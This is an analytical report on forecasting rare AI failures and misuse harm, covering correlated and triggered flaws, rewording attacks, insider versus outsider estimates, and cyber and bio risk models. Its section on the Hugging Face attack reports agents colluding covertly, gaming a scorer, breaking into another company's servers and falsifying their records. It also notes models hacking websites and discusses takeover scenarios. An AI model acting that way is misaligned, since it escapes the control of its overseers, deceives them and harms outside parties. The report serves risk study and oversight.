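All these methods assume that the test queries resemble the ones people will send. If a risky kind of request makes up 0.1% of the test but 5% of real use, the failures it causes will be 50 times as common in use as in the test. A larger test with the same mix of requests would not correct this error.

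Real users also retry or reword queries that fail. Someone who repeats a query with a one in 1,000 chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Rewording can raise the chance much more. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Users can also share a wording that works, so a query that was one in a billion may become common within days. Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of changes in the mix of queries or of users adapting.

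Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the risk of unseen queries from a sample of these rewordings. But they split the collection at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both the test and the simulated deployment. That makes the task easier than predicting what new users will ask.

An estimate also applies only to one fixed system. A company can update the model, its instructions or its filters at any time, and strictly speaking each change resets the count of clean trials to zero. A forecaster can carry over some of the old evidence, but only by assuming that the change didn't affect the behaviour.

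Finally, testers can only estimate the rate of a behaviour they think to look for. Few would have thought to check whether OpenAI's agents would take over a German-language wiki. Even when testers look for the right behaviour, grading errors can distort the estimate. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will raise about a million false alarms in a billion uses, compared with about 1,000 real cases if the true rate is one in a million. Testers need to read the flagged answers themselves or use a second, stricter check.

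### When failures share a cause

The trials in a test may not be independent. For example, 10,000 trials might consist of 100 requests, each reworded 100 times. If all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3% rather than 0.03%, which allows up to 30 million failures in a billion uses.

It can also fail in use, because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. For example, two models could each produce 1,000 failures in a billion uses on average. The first fails at random, once in a million uses. The second has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes one use in 10,000 fail, and otherwise never fails.

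| Failures in a billion uses | Random failures | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of none | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 50,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

Correlation makes it less likely here that any failure occurs, but it makes a huge number of failures possible. A hospital network or an insurer could plan for the first model's small, steady number of failures and still be ruined by the second model. The product formula near the start of this report gives the correct chance of at least one failure for the first model, but would be badly wrong for the second.

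The amount of correlation needed is tiny. For *N* uses with average failure rate *p* and correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

In the shared-flaw case, *ρ* is about 0.0001. A value this small would be very hard to detect in a test, but over a billion uses it multiplies the variance by about 100,000, which raises the standard deviation from about 32 failures to about 10,000.

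A clean test would not rule out the flaw either. A flawed model would still get through 10,000 trials without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.4%. The expected number of failures would fall from 1,000 to about 370, all still coming from the case in which the model is flawed.

Testing helps even less when the flaw has a trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every trial before then would be clean, and the 3/*n* bound would be correct for use under the test conditions, but in 2032 all the copies could fail at once. A tester could look for this trigger by giving the model false dates, but could not check every other possible trigger. A forecaster should therefore put a separate probability on a shared flaw, and not expect that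 probability to shrink in proportion to the number of clean trials.

### What an outsider can estimate

Anyone who can use a released model can run trials and calculate the 3/*n* bound. These trials include the company's filters and other safeguards, so they test the product that people use. An outsider can also estimate elicitation probabilities by repeating each query many times, but this works only for fairly common failures. With 100 answers per query, an outsider will miss a failure that has a 1% chance of occurring in each answer 37% of the time. Finding the one-in-a-million query in the worked example would take about 3 million tries at that query alone.

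Since the tail fit uses only the ten riskiest queries, Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries that seem unlikely to be among them. An outsider who does this should then measure the top ten again with fresh samples, because some queries get there by luck and using their first results would make the forecast too high. If fewer than ten queries produce a failure, there isn't enough data for the fit, and the outsider can use only the bound.

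The basic method of Dorman and colleagues needs only the model's answers, so an outsider could in principle apply it to a closed model. They would need a graded measure of the behaviour, and the company's service would have to let them submit a partly written answer for the model to continue.

The full extrapolation is practical for fixed wordings when token probabilities are available, and Jones and colleagues ran most of their tests this way. The steering method of Angell and colleagues and the methods that use internal activity require the model's weights, so outsiders can run them on open models but not on most frontier ones.

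To turn a failure rate into an expected number of failures, a forecaster needs to know how many queries people send, what they ask, how often they retry, and how many of them are trying to cause harm. For the most part, only the companies have this information. Public collections of conversations such as WildChat are a partial substitute, but they may underrepresent people who want to hide what they are doing. An outsider can still give a failure rate per million uses for each kind of query, which a company or regulator with the usage figures could convert into an expected number of failures.

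## How far outside estimates have differed from what insiders knew

Outside forecasters seldom learn how wrong their estimates about a company were, because companies rarely let anyone check. Two investigations in 2026 allow such a check. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases, most outsiders had underestimated what was happening.

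Both cases are well known because the findings were startling, so they can't be used to estimate the average error. Outsiders may have overestimated progress just as often, with nobody writing a long report when a company turned out to be progressing normally. The two cases are more useful for seeing how the errors arose and which public clues people had discounted.

### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

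A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October 2026. It interviewed staff, examined data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It also had benchmark scores for unreleased models and, as Brinsa explains, the date each became available to most employees. Those dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not request or receive a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

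The access had other gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic could decline requests and that, partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have been surprising. The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and it varies with the choice of models and assumptions:

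| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with recent internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the last row comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

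Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's result with the figure of 1.7 from an Anthropic system card. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The newest internal models changed the slope only a little, but they greatly changed how it could be interpreted. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. The old pace would add roughly 15.5 index points over the next year, while 1.9 times that pace would add about 29.

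METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including their scores makes the comparison misleading.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI's share would amount to an increase to 1.8 times the earlier pace.

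Anthropic's redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal to anyone extending the trend, but it is one of the conclusions readers are least able to check.

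### What outsiders had expected

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's range was about 35% to 43% below METR's central estimate of 2. Over a year, the difference amounts to 0.7 to 0.85 years of progress at the old pace, or 11 to 13 index points, roughly half the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

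However, the top of Greenblatt's range is also the bottom of the range that METR wouldn't have found surprising. Eleven weeks of access raised the central estimate from about 1.2 to 2, a factor of 1.7. That correction was smaller than the remaining uncertainty, which ranged from 1.3 to 3, a factor of 2.3.

Much of the disagreement probably came from estimates of how much AI was helping each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out how such help affects overall progress. More training compute and better methods both improve models, and faster researchers mainly affect the methods. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments, so speeding up the researchers alone gives diminishing returns. Cotra's simple model treats labour and experimental computing power as about equally important. The resulting pace, relative to the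 old one, can be written as

$$\text{pace} = \frac{g_c + g_m\sqrt{L}}{g_c + g_m}$$

where *g*<sub>c</sub> is the yearly progress that came from more training compute, *g*<sub>m</sub> is the progress that came from better methods, and *L* is how many times faster researchers work with AI. The square root means that researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate at which they improve methods.

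Suppose training compute used to contribute between half as much as better methods and the same amount. Different estimates of *L* then give very different results:

| Speedup of researchers | Source of the figure | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | AI Futures Project's estimate for coding | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's research staff, spring 2026 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

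The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a central estimate of 2 and a lower bound of about 1.04. Its figure is for coding, which is only part of research, so the first row may be too high. Even so, that row nearly matches Greenblatt's forecast. The model also ignores that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra calculated that doubling overall progress would at first require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times after several months of faster discovery.

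The survey figure of 4 was public, but many outsiders didn't believe it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold speedup of all technical work was very unlikely, and that believing in one would radically shorten the author's forecasts. Outsiders had good reason to doubt the figure, since software developers in METR's earlier trial had thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

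In July, Kwa (2026) estimated the speedup implied by the code figure. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa used gave a speedup of more than 2 times from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa's result was only a lower bound, and nobody outside Anthropic could test the assumption behind it, but it should have made a speedup close to 1 look less likely.

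By September, outsiders could make a simpler estimate from two public statements by Anthropic. The company said in August that the speedup was below 2 times, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Mowshowitz notes, later gave a figure of at least 1.5. The midpoint, 1.75, is within 13% of METR's estimate. The statements would have helped someone revising a forecast in October, but not someone making one in January. Using them also requires trusting a company about its own progress, when it may benefit from either a high or a low figure.

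Some outsiders had noticed the change much earlier. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the public scores for Mythos Preview to examine whether the model's lead marked the start of a faster trend. The scores then available were also consistent with a one-time jump, so a faster trend had a substantial probability but was not certain.

### Two versions of the August risk report

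Anthropic's public and private risk reports show how careful wording can leave outside readers less informed. The public version put the speedup from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could still be above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

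A reader who took "not yet" to mean that all values between 1 and 2 were equally likely would have had a central estimate of 1.5. The public phrase is consistent with the private estimate, but this reader would have put half their probability on values that Anthropic thought much less likely. The one public hint was SiliconANGLE's report that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold.

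The difference matters because a doubling was also Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. By November, Cotra thought it had probably been crossed, and Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

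Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the period used for comparison. Anthropic compares its pace with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, whereas METR's figure of 2 is relative to Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, as METR thought possible, its recent pace would be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

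The public risk report contained information that a forecaster couldn't have got from product launches, including test results for the unreleased Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A forecaster who used only the general index to adjust for unreleased models would have missed most of Model 2's advantage at the work that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal tasks.

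People with inside access also disagreed about causes. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. Staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The figure of 12 in the table came from emoji polls of staff, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

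### The first accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders learned about the attack on Hugging Face in stages. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its network. According to SuperDataScience, Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company didn't know which AI model was behind the attack.

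On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly announced that the attacker came from OpenAI. Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* described two of OpenAI's leading models gaining access to the internet and then to Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face Incident*, published later by Astral Codex Ten, instead described a single unreleased AI that tried to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym by breaking into a company that might have the answers.

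METR and Redwood Research then spent a week at OpenAI, using AI to help analyse more records than people could have read in that time. In a 91-page report published on 26 August, they reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. In less than a week, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main channel that the investigators studied.

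The agents' aim also differed from what early accounts had described. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. But they came to believe that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent the next five days in organised teams looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information about the scorer, since they no longer needed the answers. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one.

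The early accounts were wrong about scale partly because "two models" doesn't specify how many attackers there were. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each working as a separate agent. An outsider who read about two models and pictured five agents would have underestimated the number in the attack by a factor of 140. That factor describes how widely the agents cooperated but doesn't directly measure how much damage they did.

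### A clue that looked like a mistake

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, knew before starting that more than one model was involved, but had also expected something much smaller. In August, Cotra published a list of five surprises. Three were the scale, the messaging and the agents' real aim. The other two were that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that agents had made serious efforts to falsify their records.

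The most useful public clue came from news reports that the agents were "leaving notes" for each other. Cotra had seen these reports and thought they might be a garbled account of something ordinary, such as the summaries an agent writes to keep track of a long task. That was a reasonable guess, because journalists often confuse such details. A forecaster could have treated it as the most likely explanation and still given some weight to the possibility that the agents were cooperating on a large scale. For example, a forecaster might have started with a 15% chance of large-scale cooperation and judged that reports of notes were four times as likely with such cooperation as without it. The reports would then have raised the probability to about 41%, high enough to make it worth asking OpenAI how many agents had taken part.

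Another clue was that OpenAI had been slow to notice the attack, which Willison (2026) found puzzling two days after OpenAI's announcement. If a company has missed an attack on another business for days, its first description probably leaves a lot out. In July, a forecaster should therefore have used a wide range for the attack's scale and waited for someone to examine the records.

In the Anthropic case, outsiders mostly had the relevant figures but discounted them. Here they had no figure for the number of agents. Careful reasoning could have widened the range of their estimates, but it could not have led them to 700.

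### Disagreement about what the attack meant

Even with the investigators' findings, people disagreed about how alarming the incident was. Hugging Face had reported the attack before it knew whose model was responsible, and outside investigators later examined the agents' transcripts. This made it hard to believe that the incident was "a very bad marketing stunt", a possibility the software engineer Martin Alderson had raised in July.

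Cotra gave one of the most worried interpretations. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking over an AI company. Cotra expected that within six months frontier agents would be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside a company. Some readers mistook this for a prediction that a takeover itself would happen by then. The forecast is only about ability, so a forecaster would still need separate probabilities that agents would try and that nobody would stop them.

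A less alarming interpretation is that the agents were trying very hard to do well on a test, and communicating and breaking into other systems helped. This fits their interest in the scorer but fits less well with agents that gave up their own chance of success for the group. Even so, training could have taught those agents to cooperate without giving them any larger ambition. The transcripts show what the agents wrote and did, but people can still disagree about why.

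Others put more emphasis on the company's precautions. Mowshowitz attributes the incident to "total failures" at OpenAI and regards most of the harm as incidental to what the agents were pursuing. Before the incident, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued more generally, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for controlling AI through established methods such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, without relying on a model's good intentions. On that view, the main question after the attack is why the agents could reach other systems at all. Both this approach and Cotra's imply that companies should improve their controls, but they lead to different forecasts. Better controls should make another such attack much less likely if weak controls were the main cause, but the risk could still rise if more capable agents also try harder and hide better. Platformer reported that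 the findings had already renewed debate over whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to pace frontier model development.

The investigation covered activity from 7 to 13 July, and Cotra could not rule out that agents succeeded in altering old records after 13 July. The team discovered the efforts to falsify records on its second-to-last day. About 7% of the transcripts contained disguised actions, mostly in small and fairly obvious tests, but better disguises would have been harder to find. The published counts may therefore be too low, and more time with the same records wouldn't necessarily fix this.

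OpenAI's staff didn't know about the attack while it was happening, so an outsider who questioned them that week would have learned little about it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic, too, was unaware of this until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

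## Turning capability estimates into probabilities of severe harm

AI can make people much better at answering questions about a task without making them better at doing it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with AI completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. But it provides no evidence that the fourfold gain in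 accuracy on computer-based problems carries over to practical skill.

Practical skill isn't harm either. For misuse to cause severe harm, someone has to attempt it (*A*), the model has to be able to help them (*M*), the company's safeguards have to fail (*S*), society's defences have to fail (*D*), and the damage has to be large (*L*). If an AI agent acts on its own, *A* is the agent's attempt. The probability of the whole chain is

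$$P(A)\,P(M\mid A)\,P(S\mid A,M)\,P(D\mid A,M,S)\,P(L\mid A,M,S,D)$$

where the bar means "given that". The formula is exact however closely the steps are connected, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given. The usual mistake is to multiply the average success rates instead.

Suppose an attack has four steps. One attacker in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance of completing each step, and the rest have a 10% chance.

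| Step | Success rate among all attackers | Success rate among those who passed the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 43% |
| 3 | 17% | 71% |
| 4 | 17% | 79% |
| All four | 0.08% | 4.1% |

Most attackers who get through the first two steps are skilled, so they will probably get through the others. Multiplying the average success rates for each step therefore understates the risk by a factor of about 50. A capable AI model can also make success at one step correlate with success at the others, because an attacker who gets past its safeguards may have its help with all of them.

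Multiplying averages can also overstate the risk if the attackers with the most ability are the least willing to use it, as may be true of some governments. Splitting attackers into groups and estimating the risk from each group separately corrects the error in both cases.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt to fill in such a chain comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments stealing secrets. In every scenario, expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.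 The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using case studies, government and industry data, and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine specialists made estimates, discussed them and revised them. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each specialist had to make about 50 such estimates for this one scenario, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts, for the other eight scenarios.

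Murray and colleagues combined the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the final estimate is. In each round, they took all the values from the same expert, because someone who gives a high figure for one factor may do so for the others too. Such correlation can make the final range much wider. If five factors each have a 90% range spanning a factor of ten, the 90% range of their product spans a factor of about 170 when the errors are independent and 100,000 when they are perfectly correlated (assuming bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale).

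In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline, and models that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios. Risk fell in the other two scenarios, but part of the apparent fall was an artifact of the method. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average.

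Simulated experts also gave lower answers than real ones where the researchers could compare them. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, halving each of the figures for attackers, attempts and damage would reduce the total to an eighth. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

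Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, used a simpler model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* for a single danger, malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data. They divided attackers into five classes and multiplied each class's capability by its willingness to get the chance that it launches a major attack within a year. They combined the five results into the chance of at least one attack, in the same way that elicitation probabilities combine into the chance of at least one failure, then multiplied that chance by the likely damage to get the expected loss from the first attack. They compared a baseline with a scenario in which anyone can download an AI model that has no safeguards and lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful kind of attack code within three months. Expected losses were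 roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher in that scenario.

Halstead and Righetti also asked a panel directly about the overall risk. In the first round, the panel had 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments. The table gives median answers for 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
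| Increase over the baseline | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such attacks, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such attacks, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups disagreed much more about the level of risk than about how far AI would raise it. The baseline damage figures are hard to believe, though, because they are about ten times what the historical record implies, and Halstead and Righetti reject them. When the panel was asked about a single $10 billion attack, the experts' baseline answers implied a loss of only about $2.4 billion a year and the superforecasters' implied $1 billion, which is close to the record. Asking about the same danger in two ways is therefore an easy way to check whether people's estimates are consistent.

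### A model of biological misuse

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

- how many people there are with each level of training
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
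- the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated these from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews, then ran 100,000 simulations.

The baseline probability was 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then assumed that AI enabled ten more in every hundred science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped with planning. Without new safeguards, the probability rose to about 1% a year, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%. The number of people with the ability rose elevenfold, but the probability rose only sevenfold because most of the newly able people came from groups less inclined to try.

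Righetti's model is also sensitive to inputs that rise together. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, left the central estimate below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only the share of graduates who would try, to one in a million, left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000. An AI model that makes an attack easier may well make it more tempting too, so a forecaster who changes one input and holds the other fixed could miss most of the increase.

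Righetti's headline figures, 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with the AI capability, are medians of the simulated results. If those results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90% intervals imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000. A cost-benefit analysis should use the means, which are about four times as high.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's result. But they had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. On some inputs, two reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

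### What specialists and trained forecasters expect

A larger survey avoided that problem because its participants hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it when the institute and SecureBio ran the test in April 2025.

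The 1.5% figure shouldn't be taken as the current risk, because people who think an ability is five years away may imagine it arriving with many others, some of which o3 lacked. In the survey that Parry and colleagues ran later in 2025, after o3's result, the median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3%. The participants were not the same, and some may not have known about o3, but the result suggests that passing this one test mattered less than the earlier panel had supposed.

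Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 participants to predict the results of Active Site's trial.

| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Adjusting both forecasts up, or both down, would have made one of them less accurate.

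After seeing the results, participants lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half of those who answered again didn't change theirs. They said they would put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double the original figure, if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Evidently they thought most attempts would still fail at other steps.

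The virologists did worst, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Specialists in a field often give higher risks than superforecasters, as in the worm survey. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* found the same for most catastrophic biological risks in a 2022 tournament. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on near-term questions. A forecaster who has to choose between the two groups' estimates should look at the reasons behind them, or report both.

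The pattern reversed in a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median probability by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. Both questions are about "major risks from AI", but the experts' estimates differ by a factor of at least 12 because the thresholds are so far apart.

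AI models now make such forecasts too. In September 2026 the institute began publishing regular estimates from several frontier models (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. That challenge applies here, because how much a capability would raise the risk is a conditional question.

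### When a few events do most of the damage

Past damage is a good guide to future damage when events are similar in size. Wars, epidemics and computer worms aren't. A common description of such heavy-tailed harm is a power law,

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *X* is the damage from one event, *x*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest event counted and *α* sets how quickly larger events become rarer. Suppose the smallest event costs $1 billion and *α* is 1.2. The average event then costs $6 billion, but the worst 1% of events, those above about $46 billion, cause 46% of all the damage. A record of ten events has a 90% chance of containing none of those. The average in such a record would typically be a little over $3 billion, about half the true figure.

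More careful arithmetic won't fix this, because the answer depends on *α*, which can't be estimated precisely from ten events. If *α* were 1.05, the average would be $21 billion. The forecaster also has to decide where the power law stops, because the possible damage is finite.

Halstead and Righetti's two main historical cases show how much one extreme event can change an average. They estimate that the WannaCry worm cost about $1 billion in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion. They also think that worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion. Adding one such attack to the two would raise the average to $37 billion. Average deaths from epidemics are similarly sensitive to extreme events. Most of the sources Righetti compared give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than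 100 million lowers the range to 0.4–1.1 million.

Some feared events are far larger than any on record. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A curve fitted to the smaller attacks cannot show whether one this large is possible, so a forecaster needs to know how grids fail.

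### Incident records as base rates

Records still give a starting point for estimating how often something happens. Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, which gives a base rate of about 13% a year. But with only two events, even if conditions had never changed, the rate could by standard statistical methods be anything from about one such attack every two years to one every 65.

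Many events go unrecorded. Murray and colleagues note that attackers seldom disclose failed attempts, and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations or may not know they were attacked. A forecaster can try to correct for this by dividing the number of reported events by the share that people report, but that share is usually a guess and can change over time. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If the share of losses that victims reported had risen from 10% to 20%, the reported total would have doubled without any more crime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that existing estimates of the worldwide total vary widely. That makes it hard to apply a rule such as "act when AI increases cybercrime by 10%".

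Definitions can also distort incident counts. The OECD's database of AI incidents, which is drawn from news articles, has an entry titled *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), based on an article that only forecasts attacks. The OECD reasonably labels it a "hazard" rather than an incident, but someone who counted every entry would be counting predictions as events, and their total would rise whenever journalists reported more fears about AI.

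Near misses can inform a forecast when disasters are too rare to count. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because it contained an accidental off switch, and a version without one could have done far more damage. If ten independent near misses each had a 5% chance of becoming a disaster, there was about a 40% chance of at least one disaster, even if none happened. The 5% is hard to estimate, and doing so requires studying how each event stopped. An event that ended by luck should raise the forecast more than one that a defence stopped as intended.

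Near misses can also make a later disaster less likely. Individual hackers released many large worms between 1998 and 2005, but such attacks then declined as companies improved their security. The attack on Hugging Face could make a worse one more or less likely, depending on how much AI companies change in response. A forecaster should treat a near miss as evidence that a particular route to disaster exists, and check whether anyone has since closed it.

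### Are these probabilities spuriously precise?

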